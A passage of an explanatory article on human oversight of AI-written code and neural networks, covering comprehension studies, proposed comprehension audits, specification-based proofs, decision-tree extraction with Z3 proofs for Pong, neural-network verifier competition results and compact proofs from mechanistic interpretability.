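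| Had it do all the work | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The first and fourth groups worked in nearly the same way, except that the first asked follow-up questions about the code. The 86% comes from two people, too few to show that programmers can let AI write everything as long as they ask it to explain the result. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers from the start. Only the comparison between 50% and 67% is based on random assignment.

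The experiment does not show that experienced engineers understand less of a system they already know when AI adds code to it. Participants also took the quiz immediately after the task, so it does not show what people would remember months later, when a fault is likely to appear.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested how well students remembered programs they had written, 29 of them with AI and 26 without. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the first group and 85% of the second could accurately recall a line from their own submission. Two days later, 41% of the students who had used AI could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recall is a poor measure of understanding, since a programmer may know how a program works without remembering its wording, but someone who cannot recall any line probably never read the code closely.

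AI can also explain existing code, which might make up for some of this loss. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) gave people pieces of code to understand, with or without an AI assistant, and asked four questions about each piece. The assistant did not measurably change their scores. People using it reacted 11.2% more slowly in a test of mental workload, although they did not report working harder. The questions may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, because participants answered all four correctly for about half of the pieces.

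### Examining the people responsible

If counting reviews cannot show whether anyone understands a program, a company could ask its programmers to explain the program. Bodkin and colleagues propose to make this a condition for continuing AI development, through what they call comprehension audits. These are oral examinations, similar to the defence of a doctoral thesis:

1. Auditors with access to the company's code and plans choose a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of separate changes. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.
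2. The auditors study the contribution without telling those people. They then call a meeting at short notice, to prevent cramming.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what they made, why they designed it that way, and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to compose answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the contribution.
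4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect of the work, at least one contributor must be able to answer their questions.
5. After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified that people understand it. Repeated failures cost the responsible unit its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. The contributors can appeal, and the company may not punish them for a failure.

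The auditors choose some contributions because they look risky and others at random. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, because the chance of missing them all is 0.75<sup>17</sup>, or less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 random audits for the same chance. These figures assume that the auditors always recognise a lack of understanding.

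How much the contributors must understand depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, what the code does, how people carried out the work |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited understanding | The inside of the AI model, the root causes of its behaviour |

Bodkin and colleagues make a large concession in the last row because nobody in the industry can fully explain how a large neural network behaves, so every team would fail a stricter test. A team can pass by explaining the software that trained a model, without knowing why the model does what it does. In the warehouse, the programmers could pass an audit of their speed controller if they understood their training program and test results, even though they could not say what the network's weights do.

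An invented case in the proposal shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has built software, about 70% of it written by AI, that tries many ways of training a model further and automatically passes the best result to other teams. It ranks the results by a score that combines accuracy, a set of regression tests and a safety measure. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the ranking leaves out runs that stopped early. When the auditor asks where the code does this, another team member looks and finds that the code instead fills in an unfinished run's missing measurements with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first partly because of a safety score that was never measured, and nobody knows whether this has happened.

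The team fails, although its software had passed its automated tests and people had reviewed every change. The case is a plausible example of how someone can understand a program's design and still be wrong about what the code does. But it is fictional, and a language model drafted it, so it is not evidence that audits would find such faults in practice.

In a second invented case, an engineer sees a benchmark result shift by six points, reruns the test on another machine and reports the new result, which looks normal. The engineer can list three possible causes but does not know which is right, and admits to having no good reason for discarding the first result. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous. A pass therefore means that people know what they did and what they don't know, even if they did not do it well.

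The ban on AI help during the meeting is important because finished work no longer shows how much its author knows. Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers who practise with AI can produce the same work even though one has used it to learn and the other to avoid learning. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming website and checked which ones qualified for two international contests that prohibit AI. The results suggest that the contests admit users who learned with AI and exclude those who used it to avoid learning. However, a contest tests general skill, and a skilled programmer may still know nothing about a particular program.

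No AI company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time needed to set up access. They point out that if a trial found no gaps in understanding, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed the gaps. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may also hesitate to fail it.

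The proposal builds on an idea from Lin and colleagues, who argued earlier in 2026 that oversight becomes meaningless below a minimum level of human understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, organisations would regularly test people without AI assistance to see whether they are above the threshold, and act if they are not. But a person can understand some parts of a program much better than others. The leader in the first invented case understood most of the software very well but was wrong about the part that mattered for safety. A useful threshold would have to specify which parts of a program people must understand, and how well, as the audits are meant to do.

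### Reading only the specification

People may not need to understand AI-written code if they can get a proof that it does what they want. In this approach, AI writes a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Separate software checks the proof, and people read only the specification, however long the program is.

In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) use this method to control AI agents that must follow written rules, such as a telephone company's rules on what to check before changing a customer's data plan. A language model translates the rules into a formal specification in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For each rule, the model then writes a program to detect violations and a proof that the program detects exactly the violations the specification describes. A person needs to check the specification, but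 not the programs or the proofs.

While the agent works, these programs check its steps. If they find a violation, the agent gets feedback and tries again, and after too many failed attempts it gives no answer. In a test with telephone customer service, checking programs generated from the written rules raised the share of tasks that a fairly small model completed from 32% to 87%. This result does not show whether a person would notice a mistake in the specification.

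The guarantee also depends on the programs receiving accurate facts. A language model often has to extract these facts, such as what the agent has decided so far, from the agent's reasoning. If it extracts them incorrectly, even a program that has been proved correct will check the wrong facts. Some rules are also hard to state formally. Bhat and colleagues give the example of "prioritize customer satisfaction".

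Even for a simple task, it is easy to write a specification that allows the wrong program. Suppose the warehouse wants a program that sorts the weights of its loads from lightest to heaviest. For loads of 40, 12 and 12 kilograms, the correct output is 12, 12, 40. Somebody writes the obvious requirement, that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. The table shows what can go wrong as they add further requirements:

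| Requirement added | A wrong program that still meets the specification | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| Each number is at least as large as the one before | Always return an empty list | (nothing) |
| The output is as long as the input | Return a zero for every load | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | Repeat the lightest weight | 12, 12, 12 |
| Every number in the input occurs in the output | List each different weight once, in order, then repeat the heaviest to fill the list | 12, 40, 40 |

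Each of these programs meets its specification for every possible input, so a proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The fourth specification looks complete, but its fault appears only when two loads weigh the same. The correct requirement is that each number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. Together with the first requirement, this allows only the right answer.

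A reviewer who missed the fault when reading the specification could still find it by inventing wrong outputs, such as 12, 40, 40, and checking whether the specification rejects them. This takes some imagination, but far less work than understanding a large program. The final specification for sorting has two short requirements, while a fast sorting program may have dozens of lines.

The final specification can still be wrong for the warehouse. If workers load the robot in the order of the list, they will put the lightest boxes at the bottom and the heaviest on top. Boxes will then get crushed because somebody specified the wrong order, even though the program is provably correct.

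When a program is proved to meet a specification, people have a form of control over it that does not depend on understanding its code. They can correct the program by changing a requirement and having AI write and prove a new version. This is an exception to the claim that people need to know why a program behaves as it does in order to correct it, as long as they can say what they want. It is less helpful for much of the code at AI companies, because nobody can yet write a precise specification for a training program that produces a trustworthy model.

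The approach also shifts the problem from understanding the code to understanding the specification. If AI also writes the specification, a hurried administrator may approve it as carelessly as programmers approve code, so auditors would have good reason to test whether people understand it. In Bodkin and colleagues' invented case, one line stating that an unfinished run must never win would have prevented the fault, but the team would not have thought to write it because the leader believed the software already worked that way.

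When a specification turns out to be incomplete, as the steel-rolling controller's did, readable code lets people examine the lines that caused a failure and work out which requirement is missing.

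## Formal verification: proving what a structured program will do

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every situation the specification covers. For a sorting program, the proof concerns the single output produced for each input. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects the next situation, so the proof has to show that no permitted starting situation ever leads to a forbidden state, such as a moving robot touching a person.

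Tests cannot show what a program will do in every situation when there are infinitely many. In a simplified version of Pong, five numbers describe the game at any moment: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical speed, and the paddle's position. Trying only 100 values of each would take 10 billion games, and the player could still miss a ball that started between two of those values. A proof avoids this problem by covering whole regions at once, such as every distance below 2 metres in the warehouse robot's rule.

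This kind of reasoning is easiest when the program divides situations into simple regions, as a decision tree does. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore trained a neural network, copied its behaviour into a tree and proved properties of the tree. Delfosse and colleagues later used their method, VIPER, to make the tree that revealed that a Pong agent was following its opponent.

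### Copying a network into a tree

VIPER imitates the network in rounds, much like Verma and colleagues' search for racing programs. It fits a tree to the network's recorded actions and lets the tree play. It then adds the situations the tree encountered to the data, labelled with the actions the network would take in them, and fits a new tree. After a fixed number of rounds (80 for Atari Pong), it keeps the best tree.

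VIPER also weights each situation by how bad a mistake there could be. In each round, it samples situations in proportion to these weights and fits the tree to that sample.

The weight of a situation *s* is

weight(*s*) = V(*s*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> Q(*s*, *a*)

where V(*s*) is the total reward the network can expect if it plays on as usual, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the total if it first takes action *a* and then plays as usual. The formula subtracts the lowest Q from V, so the weight is the amount of reward that the worst possible action would cost.

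Suppose a player earns one point for every step the game lasts, and the network predicts 200 more points in each of two situations. In the first, the ball is at the top of the screen, and there is plenty of time to correct even the worst move, so the weight is 0. In the second, the ball is about to reach the end of the paddle, and a move in the wrong direction ends the game, so the weight is 200. Without weights, a tree that is wrong in 1% of situations looks excellent, even if the ball is about to reach the paddle in every situation it gets wrong.

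The formula weights each situation by its worst action, which may not be the mistake the tree is likely to make. If moving left would lose the game but staying still and moving right are equally good, the situation gets the full weight. The tree may then use up questions on choosing between the two good actions.

Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes (counting both questions and final actions) for a perfect score at Atari Pong, compared with 7,967 without the weights. Kohler and colleagues did not find this advantage when they tried both methods on the original Atari game. Their trees could compare two quantities in one question, which may explain the difference.

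### A proof that the paddle never misses

Bastani and colleagues did their most complete proof on the simplified game, which they call toy Pong. A wall replaces the opponent, the ball bounces without losing speed, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen. The game ends if the player misses the ball. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball moves 1 to 2 units up or down per step.

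The network got a perfect score in 50 games of 250 steps, and VIPER turned it into a tree with 31 nodes that also played perfectly. But by the same calculation as for the warehouse network, 50 perfect games show with 95% confidence only that the player loses fewer than about 6% of games.

A proof that the tree never loses has to cover games of any length. Bastani and colleagues made this manageable by defining a safe region, the upper half of the screen, where the ball's height is between 10 and 20. If every ball that starts in this region comes back to it, the game can never end, because each return counts as a new start. A full trip down the screen and up again is 40 units, and the slowest ball moves 1 unit per step, so checking 40 steps is enough.

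The statement to prove is then

(M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> and … and M<sub>40</sub> and U<sub>0</sub>) implies (U<sub>1</sub> or U<sub>2</sub> or … or U<sub>40</sub>)

Here U<sub>*t*</sub> means that the ball is in the upper half at step *t*. M<sub>*t*</sub> means that the situation at step *t* follows from the previous one, given the rules of the game and the tree's move. M<sub>*t*</sub> is easy to write down because the tree's questions and the walls divide all situations into a limited number of regions, and a simple linear equation describes what happens in each. For example, when the ball is in the middle of the screen and the tree chooses to stay still, each step adds the ball's speed to its position and leaves the other three numbers unchanged.

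Bastani and colleagues gave the opposite of this statement to Z3, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The opposite describes a game that obeys the rules, starts with the ball in the upper half and does not have it there again within 40 steps. If Z3 proves that no such game exists, the tree never loses. If one exists, Z3 can produce it, and the programmers can replay it. (They actually used a slightly simpler version, in which a falling ball only has to be rising again.)

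Z3 found such a game. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The researchers studied this counterexample and found two repairs. They could add a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in the region where the tree had failed, or they could lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

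The added question corrects the program, while the longer paddle changes the game so that the fault no longer matters. Engineers who can't alter the machine can only correct the program, and to do that they have to find the bad action in the tree. Copying the network may have introduced the fault, since the same starting position did not defeat the original network. Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether some other position would.

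### Checking times

For Atari Pong, the researchers had no equations for how the game behaves, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They instead checked the tree's robustness, which is how much the inputs can change before the tree chooses a different action. This check requires no model of the game, but it doesn't show that the action is good, since a player that always stays still is also perfectly robust.

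| Policy | What the software checked | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 3 nodes, balancing a pole on a cart | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Tree with 31 nodes, toy Pong | The paddle never misses | Under 5 seconds |
| Tree with 769 nodes, Atari Pong | Robustness in one situation | Under 3 seconds |
| Neural network, Atari Pong | Robustness in one situation | 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and one check unfinished after an hour |

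The tree is quicker to check because it has only 385 endpoints. For each endpoint with a different action, the software calculates how much the inputs would have to change to reach it. In the most common kind of network, each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero. A network with 300 neurons therefore has up to 2<sup>300</sup> (about 10<sup>90</sup>) combinations of these states, although a well-designed program can rule out most of them without checking each one separately.

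The comparison covers only five situations, and Reluplex, the verifier used on the network, dates from 2017. Network verifiers have become much faster since then, so these times do not show how large the gap is today.

### Trees that are too large to follow

A person can follow any single decision in a large tree by answering its questions in order. Bastani and colleagues allowed at most 16 questions in a row when they compared tree sizes. But to know what the 769-node tree does in general, the person would have to keep track of 384 questions and how they combine. They also made a tree for a simulated running robot with 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to keep in mind. The tree did almost as well as the network it copied.

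Researchers who want people to understand trees keep them much smaller. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) allows at most six questions in a row, which still permits up to 63 questions in total. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) found that trees with seven questions came close to the best possible score in 8 of 13 small problems. Vos and Verwer searched directly for the best tree of that size, because a small tree that imitates a more complex policy uses some of its questions on situations it will never reach. Both limits are based on the general view that small trees are understandable, and neither paper measured how large a tree can get before people lose track.

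Z3 and similar programs have no such limit on memory, so a tree can be much too large for people to understand and still be easy to verify.

### Proofs about networks that nobody has interpreted

Software can also prove some properties of a network without first copying it into a tree. The usual method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each neuron can have over all permitted inputs. If the highest possible score for every wrong answer is below the lowest possible score for the right one, the network will choose the right answer for all of those inputs.

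Often these ranges are too wide. Suppose two neurons pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but the ranges alone would allow anything from −1 to 1. The software can narrow this to between −0.5 and 0.5 by treating inputs below and above 0.5 separately, and can narrow it further by splitting again. The best verifiers also track how neurons depend on the same inputs. The result is a long list of ranges and cases that gives a person no usable reasons for the network's behaviour.

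Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers did on such problems in July 2026. The networks varied greatly in size:

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten requirements on which turns the network advises |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
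| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate responds sensibly when some sensor readings shift |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when certain pixels change |

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This success rate is high, but participants voted on which sets of problems to include, and the organisers of some sets had simplified the networks to make them easier to verify. None of the problems required a proof about a whole language model.

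The properties that verifiers check are also modest. In one set of problems, the verifier checks whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Nobody can use a verifier to prove that a car's network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain a pedestrian.

Proofs become harder to find as the permitted changes grow. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to make robustness provable. One of them labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be labelled correctly if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. On six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 problems were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

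The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once, and another verifier did so 94 times. When two verifiers give conflicting answers, the organisers run the counterexample to see whether it works. If a verifier wrongly reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, the mistake may go unnoticed. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the running network may behave differently in borderline cases.

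Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, over two months under the direction of two researchers. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people have AI write without closely studying the code. If the developers have not read Vibecheck's code closely, there is even more reason to want proofs that can be checked separately.

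### A theorem that was certain before people understood it

In October 2026, an AI system settled a famous question in computer science with a proof that people could rely on before they understood it. The question concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. A formula with *n* variables has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> time, for some fixed *c* greater than 0.

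On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had found a method whose running time grows more slowly than that. The company published a machine-checked proof in Lean. Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that it was safe to consider the hypothesis "toast", although he had not verified the proof himself.

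Understanding the manuscripts took longer. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes them as "raw research data" and explains that the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month after the announcement Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

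People also had to work out what the theorem meant in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read the statement that Lean had checked and confirmed that it expressed the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's. Szeider then calculated when the new method starts to differ from trying every combination. For the version with the best bound, the formula must have at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number that the original paper does not give and that is far more than any computer could store. The hypothesis is therefore false, but this method will not solve any real 3-SAT problem faster.

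Checking every step by hand doesn't guarantee understanding either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a difficult proof, until every step seemed right. When Fortnow started presenting the details, the supervisor asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing". Fortnow gained that understanding years later, when writing a different proof of the same result with a colleague.

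A programmer with a proof that a controller is safe may be in a similar position. The proof is enough for the controller as it stands. Software can check a changed version, in seconds if it is as simple as the toy Pong tree. But if the check fails, the programmer needs some idea of why the old version worked to be able to repair the new one.

### What people still have to understand

However reliable a proof is, people must first check that its specification matches what they want. One of the trees that balanced a pole on a cart had a perfect score, which only required the pole to stay up. Bastani and colleagues found that this tree was not stable, meaning it did not bring the pole and cart to rest at their target. Anyone who wanted a steady cart would have had to notice the difference and ask for a different proof.

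Specifications can also contain simple slips. In the printed paper, the rules for how the ball moves in each region of toy Pong are joined with "or" when they should be joined with "and". Each rule has the form "if the ball is in this region, it moves this way", so it is automatically true when the ball is in any other region. With "or", one true rule satisfies the whole condition, so the condition is always true and the ball could jump anywhere. The researchers' software must have used a correct version, because otherwise Z3 could have found a losing game every time.

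The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. If the conditions contradicted each other, no game could satisfy them, so Z3 would find no losing games and report a proof. The programmers would have to notice that the proof didn't apply to any possible game.

People must also judge whether the model of the environment is good enough. In toy Pong the model is exact, because the researchers invented the game. For the pole on the cart, they replaced the true equations of motion with a linear approximation and checked only ten steps ahead, while their test runs lasted 200 steps. For the warehouse robot, engineers would have to make assumptions about people, such as a maximum walking speed, and the proof would not cover anyone who moves faster.

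Finally, they need to know what each variable stands for. Ladner and colleagues include a set of problems about chatbots, in which a small network has to recognise questions such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Researchers rewrite the sentence in various ways, find the smallest box that contains all the resulting points, and ask for a proof that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers infinitely many points, but most of them may not correspond to any sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box.

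A physical measurement can mislead people in the same way. Suppose the engineers prove that the warehouse robot always orders a stop when the variable "distance" is below 2 metres. If the sensor sits half a metre behind the front bumper, a worker can be just over 1.5 metres from the bumper before the robot has to order a stop. The engineers can discover this only by checking where the sensor is mounted.

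## Using knowledge of a network's workings to prove things about it

Most network verifiers don't use knowledge of the algorithm a network has learned. They can show that a label stays the same when an image changes slightly, but rarely how often a network is right over all its possible inputs. Running the network on every input would prove that, but it takes too long for all but the smallest tasks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers first work out which algorithm the network has learned, then use that knowledge to cover many inputs with one calculation. If this works, understanding a network helps people verify it as well as repair it.

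### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network began training from a different random starting point. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

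Each network has a single layer, which combines the four numbers in a weighted average. By examining the weights, the researchers found that the networks work in two steps:

1. Larger numbers count for more in the average. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share by about 3.4.
2. The network copies what it has averaged into its output, so the number with the largest share normally gets the highest score.

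For the sequence 17, 40, 42, 5, the number 42 has a share of about 92% and 40 has nearly all the rest. Even in the sequence 41, 41, 41, 42, the single 42 has about 53%, more than the three 41s together. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

This explanation is easy to follow but approximate. The real networks also contain small effects of the order and the last number, along with numerical leftovers that fit no pattern. A proof has to show that these do not combine to produce a wrong answer.

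### What a shorter proof costs

A compact proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a percentage from the network's weights, and the argument shows that this percentage can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. If the researchers don't know what some part of the network does, they write the program to calculate the percentage as if that part lowers accuracy as much as possible.

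| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2<sup>47</sup> (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that the network takes a weighted average. In the sequence 17, 40, 42, 5, the largest number is 42 and the last is 5. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right whenever the remaining places contain only 17s, and right whenever they contain only 40s, it is also right when they contain both. The program therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other. This takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

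The third proof also relies on the two steps inside the network. Numbers far below the largest have such small shares that the program can treat them as a group and check only the worst case. The program also assumes the worst case for the small direct effect of the last number, instead of calculating it for each combination of last and largest number. This reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points.

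Accuracy guarantees become loose partly because a short program calculates the worst value of each part of the network separately, even when those values can never occur together. The same problem makes the ranges that ordinary verifiers calculate too wide. Gross and colleagues tighten the guarantee by moving the average effect of one part into another before they calculate the worst case. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

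They tried 102 proof strategies, the first two in the table and 100 variants of the third, on all 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees, and some guaranteed almost nothing. The guarantee also depended on how faithful the explanation was. Some variants use a simple pattern in which a number's share depends only on its size, and allow for the worst case in whatever the pattern leaves out. The pattern leaves out almost nothing in some networks and more in others. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher in networks that fitted the pattern better. The trend was clearest for one group of proofs, where the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

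Testing these networks on 10,000 random sequences would very probably measure their accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points, without any need for a compact proof. A proof is more useful than a test when it rules out rare failures, but a guarantee of 70% accuracy still allows failures in up to 30% of cases. The method will be useful for safety only if short proofs can guarantee accuracy much closer to 100%.

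### Small errors that nobody can explain

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Suppose a thousand parts of a network each add an error of 0.001, some upward and some downward. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.03. If nobody can prove that they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 1, which is what they would add up to if they were all in the same direction.

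This happened even in the tiny networks that find the largest number. The shares come from multiplying several tables of weights together. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a simple pattern and lose little. Simplifying each table before multiplying took less work, but it made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the guarantee worthless.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. In that case, even people who understood a network's algorithm perfectly could not write a short proof about it. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of the worst case. These estimates would be much tighter but could be wrong, so programmers would lose the certainty of a proof.

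### Proofs as tests of an explanation

A proof that is too loose to certify a network can still show how good an explanation of the network is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which applies ideas from the philosophy of science to interpretability, describes compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism. A tight guarantee indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof indicates that it is simple.

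Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this test to settle a disagreement. There are 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf. Given two rearrangements, a network has to output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Two earlier groups of researchers had published different explanations of how this kind of network does it.

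Wu and colleagues found a structure that both groups had missed, and turned their own explanation into a proof:

1. They build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. They calculate by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network. Because of its symmetry, this lead is the same for every pair of rearrangements, so one calculation is enough.
3. For each pair, they calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
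4. If the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must also give the right answer for that pair.

The researchers applied the proof to 100 networks. This took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 pairs. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee turned out not to work as the researchers had thought. Among the 55 networks that did fit the explanation, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%.

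One of the two earlier explanations produced a guarantee of 0% for every network. The evidence for it had come from experiments that altered parts of a network and observed the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still tended to support it. Programmers who rely on such experiments may therefore accept a false explanation. However, the failed proof does not conclusively refute the explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that it contains correct observations, and that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof.

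In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network, but they treated its layer of 512 neurons as a black box and checked it by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area would give the right result. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the curve stays close to the top of each rectangle, and a program can calculate an upper limit on the total error without running the network.

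For the network studied most closely, this method proves that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the correct value, depending on the part of the calculation. The actual error is only 3% to 5%. The proof therefore confirms that the layer works roughly as described, but its error bound is 11 to 16 times too high. It also covers only this layer and does not show how often the whole network is right.

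### Proofs from crosscoders

Researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could, in principle, construct them automatically. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers of a network with one shared list of features. The proof follows the features through the network and limits the error after each layer:

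error after the layer ≤ *K* × error before the layer + new error

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If *K* is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.1, the limit on the total error is 0.1 after the first layer, 0.3 after the second, 0.7 after the third and 1.5 after the fourth. Real models have many layers, so the limit can soon be larger than any value the network computes.

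Part of the new error arises because features interact. Suppose a neuron switches on only when its input exceeds 1, and two features each contribute 0.7. Either feature alone leaves the neuron off, but both together switch it on, so an account that treats the features separately will be wrong. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, a crosscoder with the penalty retained about 60% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

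So far, the proofs give a meaningful limit within a single layer, but the limit for the full model is so loose that it guarantees nothing.

### Circuits with guarantees

Other researchers have tried to guarantee something about the explanation of a network. One such explanation is a circuit, a part of the network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually look for a circuit by switching off other parts and checking, on a sample of inputs, that the output stays about the same. But the circuit may stop matching the network when the input changes slightly.

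Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a network verifier to search for circuits. They start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time. After each removal, they give the remaining circuit and the full network the same input. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount for any image in a small region around the chosen images. If the proof fails, they put the part back.

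The table compares their circuits with ordinary ones on four sets of images:

| Images | Ordinary circuits that matched throughout the region | Parts in the circuit, ordinary and certified | Time, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 seconds and 10 minutes |
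| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 seconds and 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits matched, because the method accepts only circuits that do. They are only slightly larger than ordinary circuits but took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to find.

People also want a circuit to contain nothing unnecessary, but removing one part at a time does not always achieve this. If two parts cancel each other out, removing only one breaks the circuit, so the search keeps both even though neither is needed. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the verifier also covers every combination of values that the removed parts could take.

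*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that the circuit which researchers find can depend on which examples they use. The method runs an existing search many times, each time on a random selection of the examples, and keeps only the parts that the search includes nearly every time. Suppose each run has a 90% chance of leaving out any given example, and a part must appear in more than 95% of runs to be kept. Then the method guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to five examples would not change its decision about that part.

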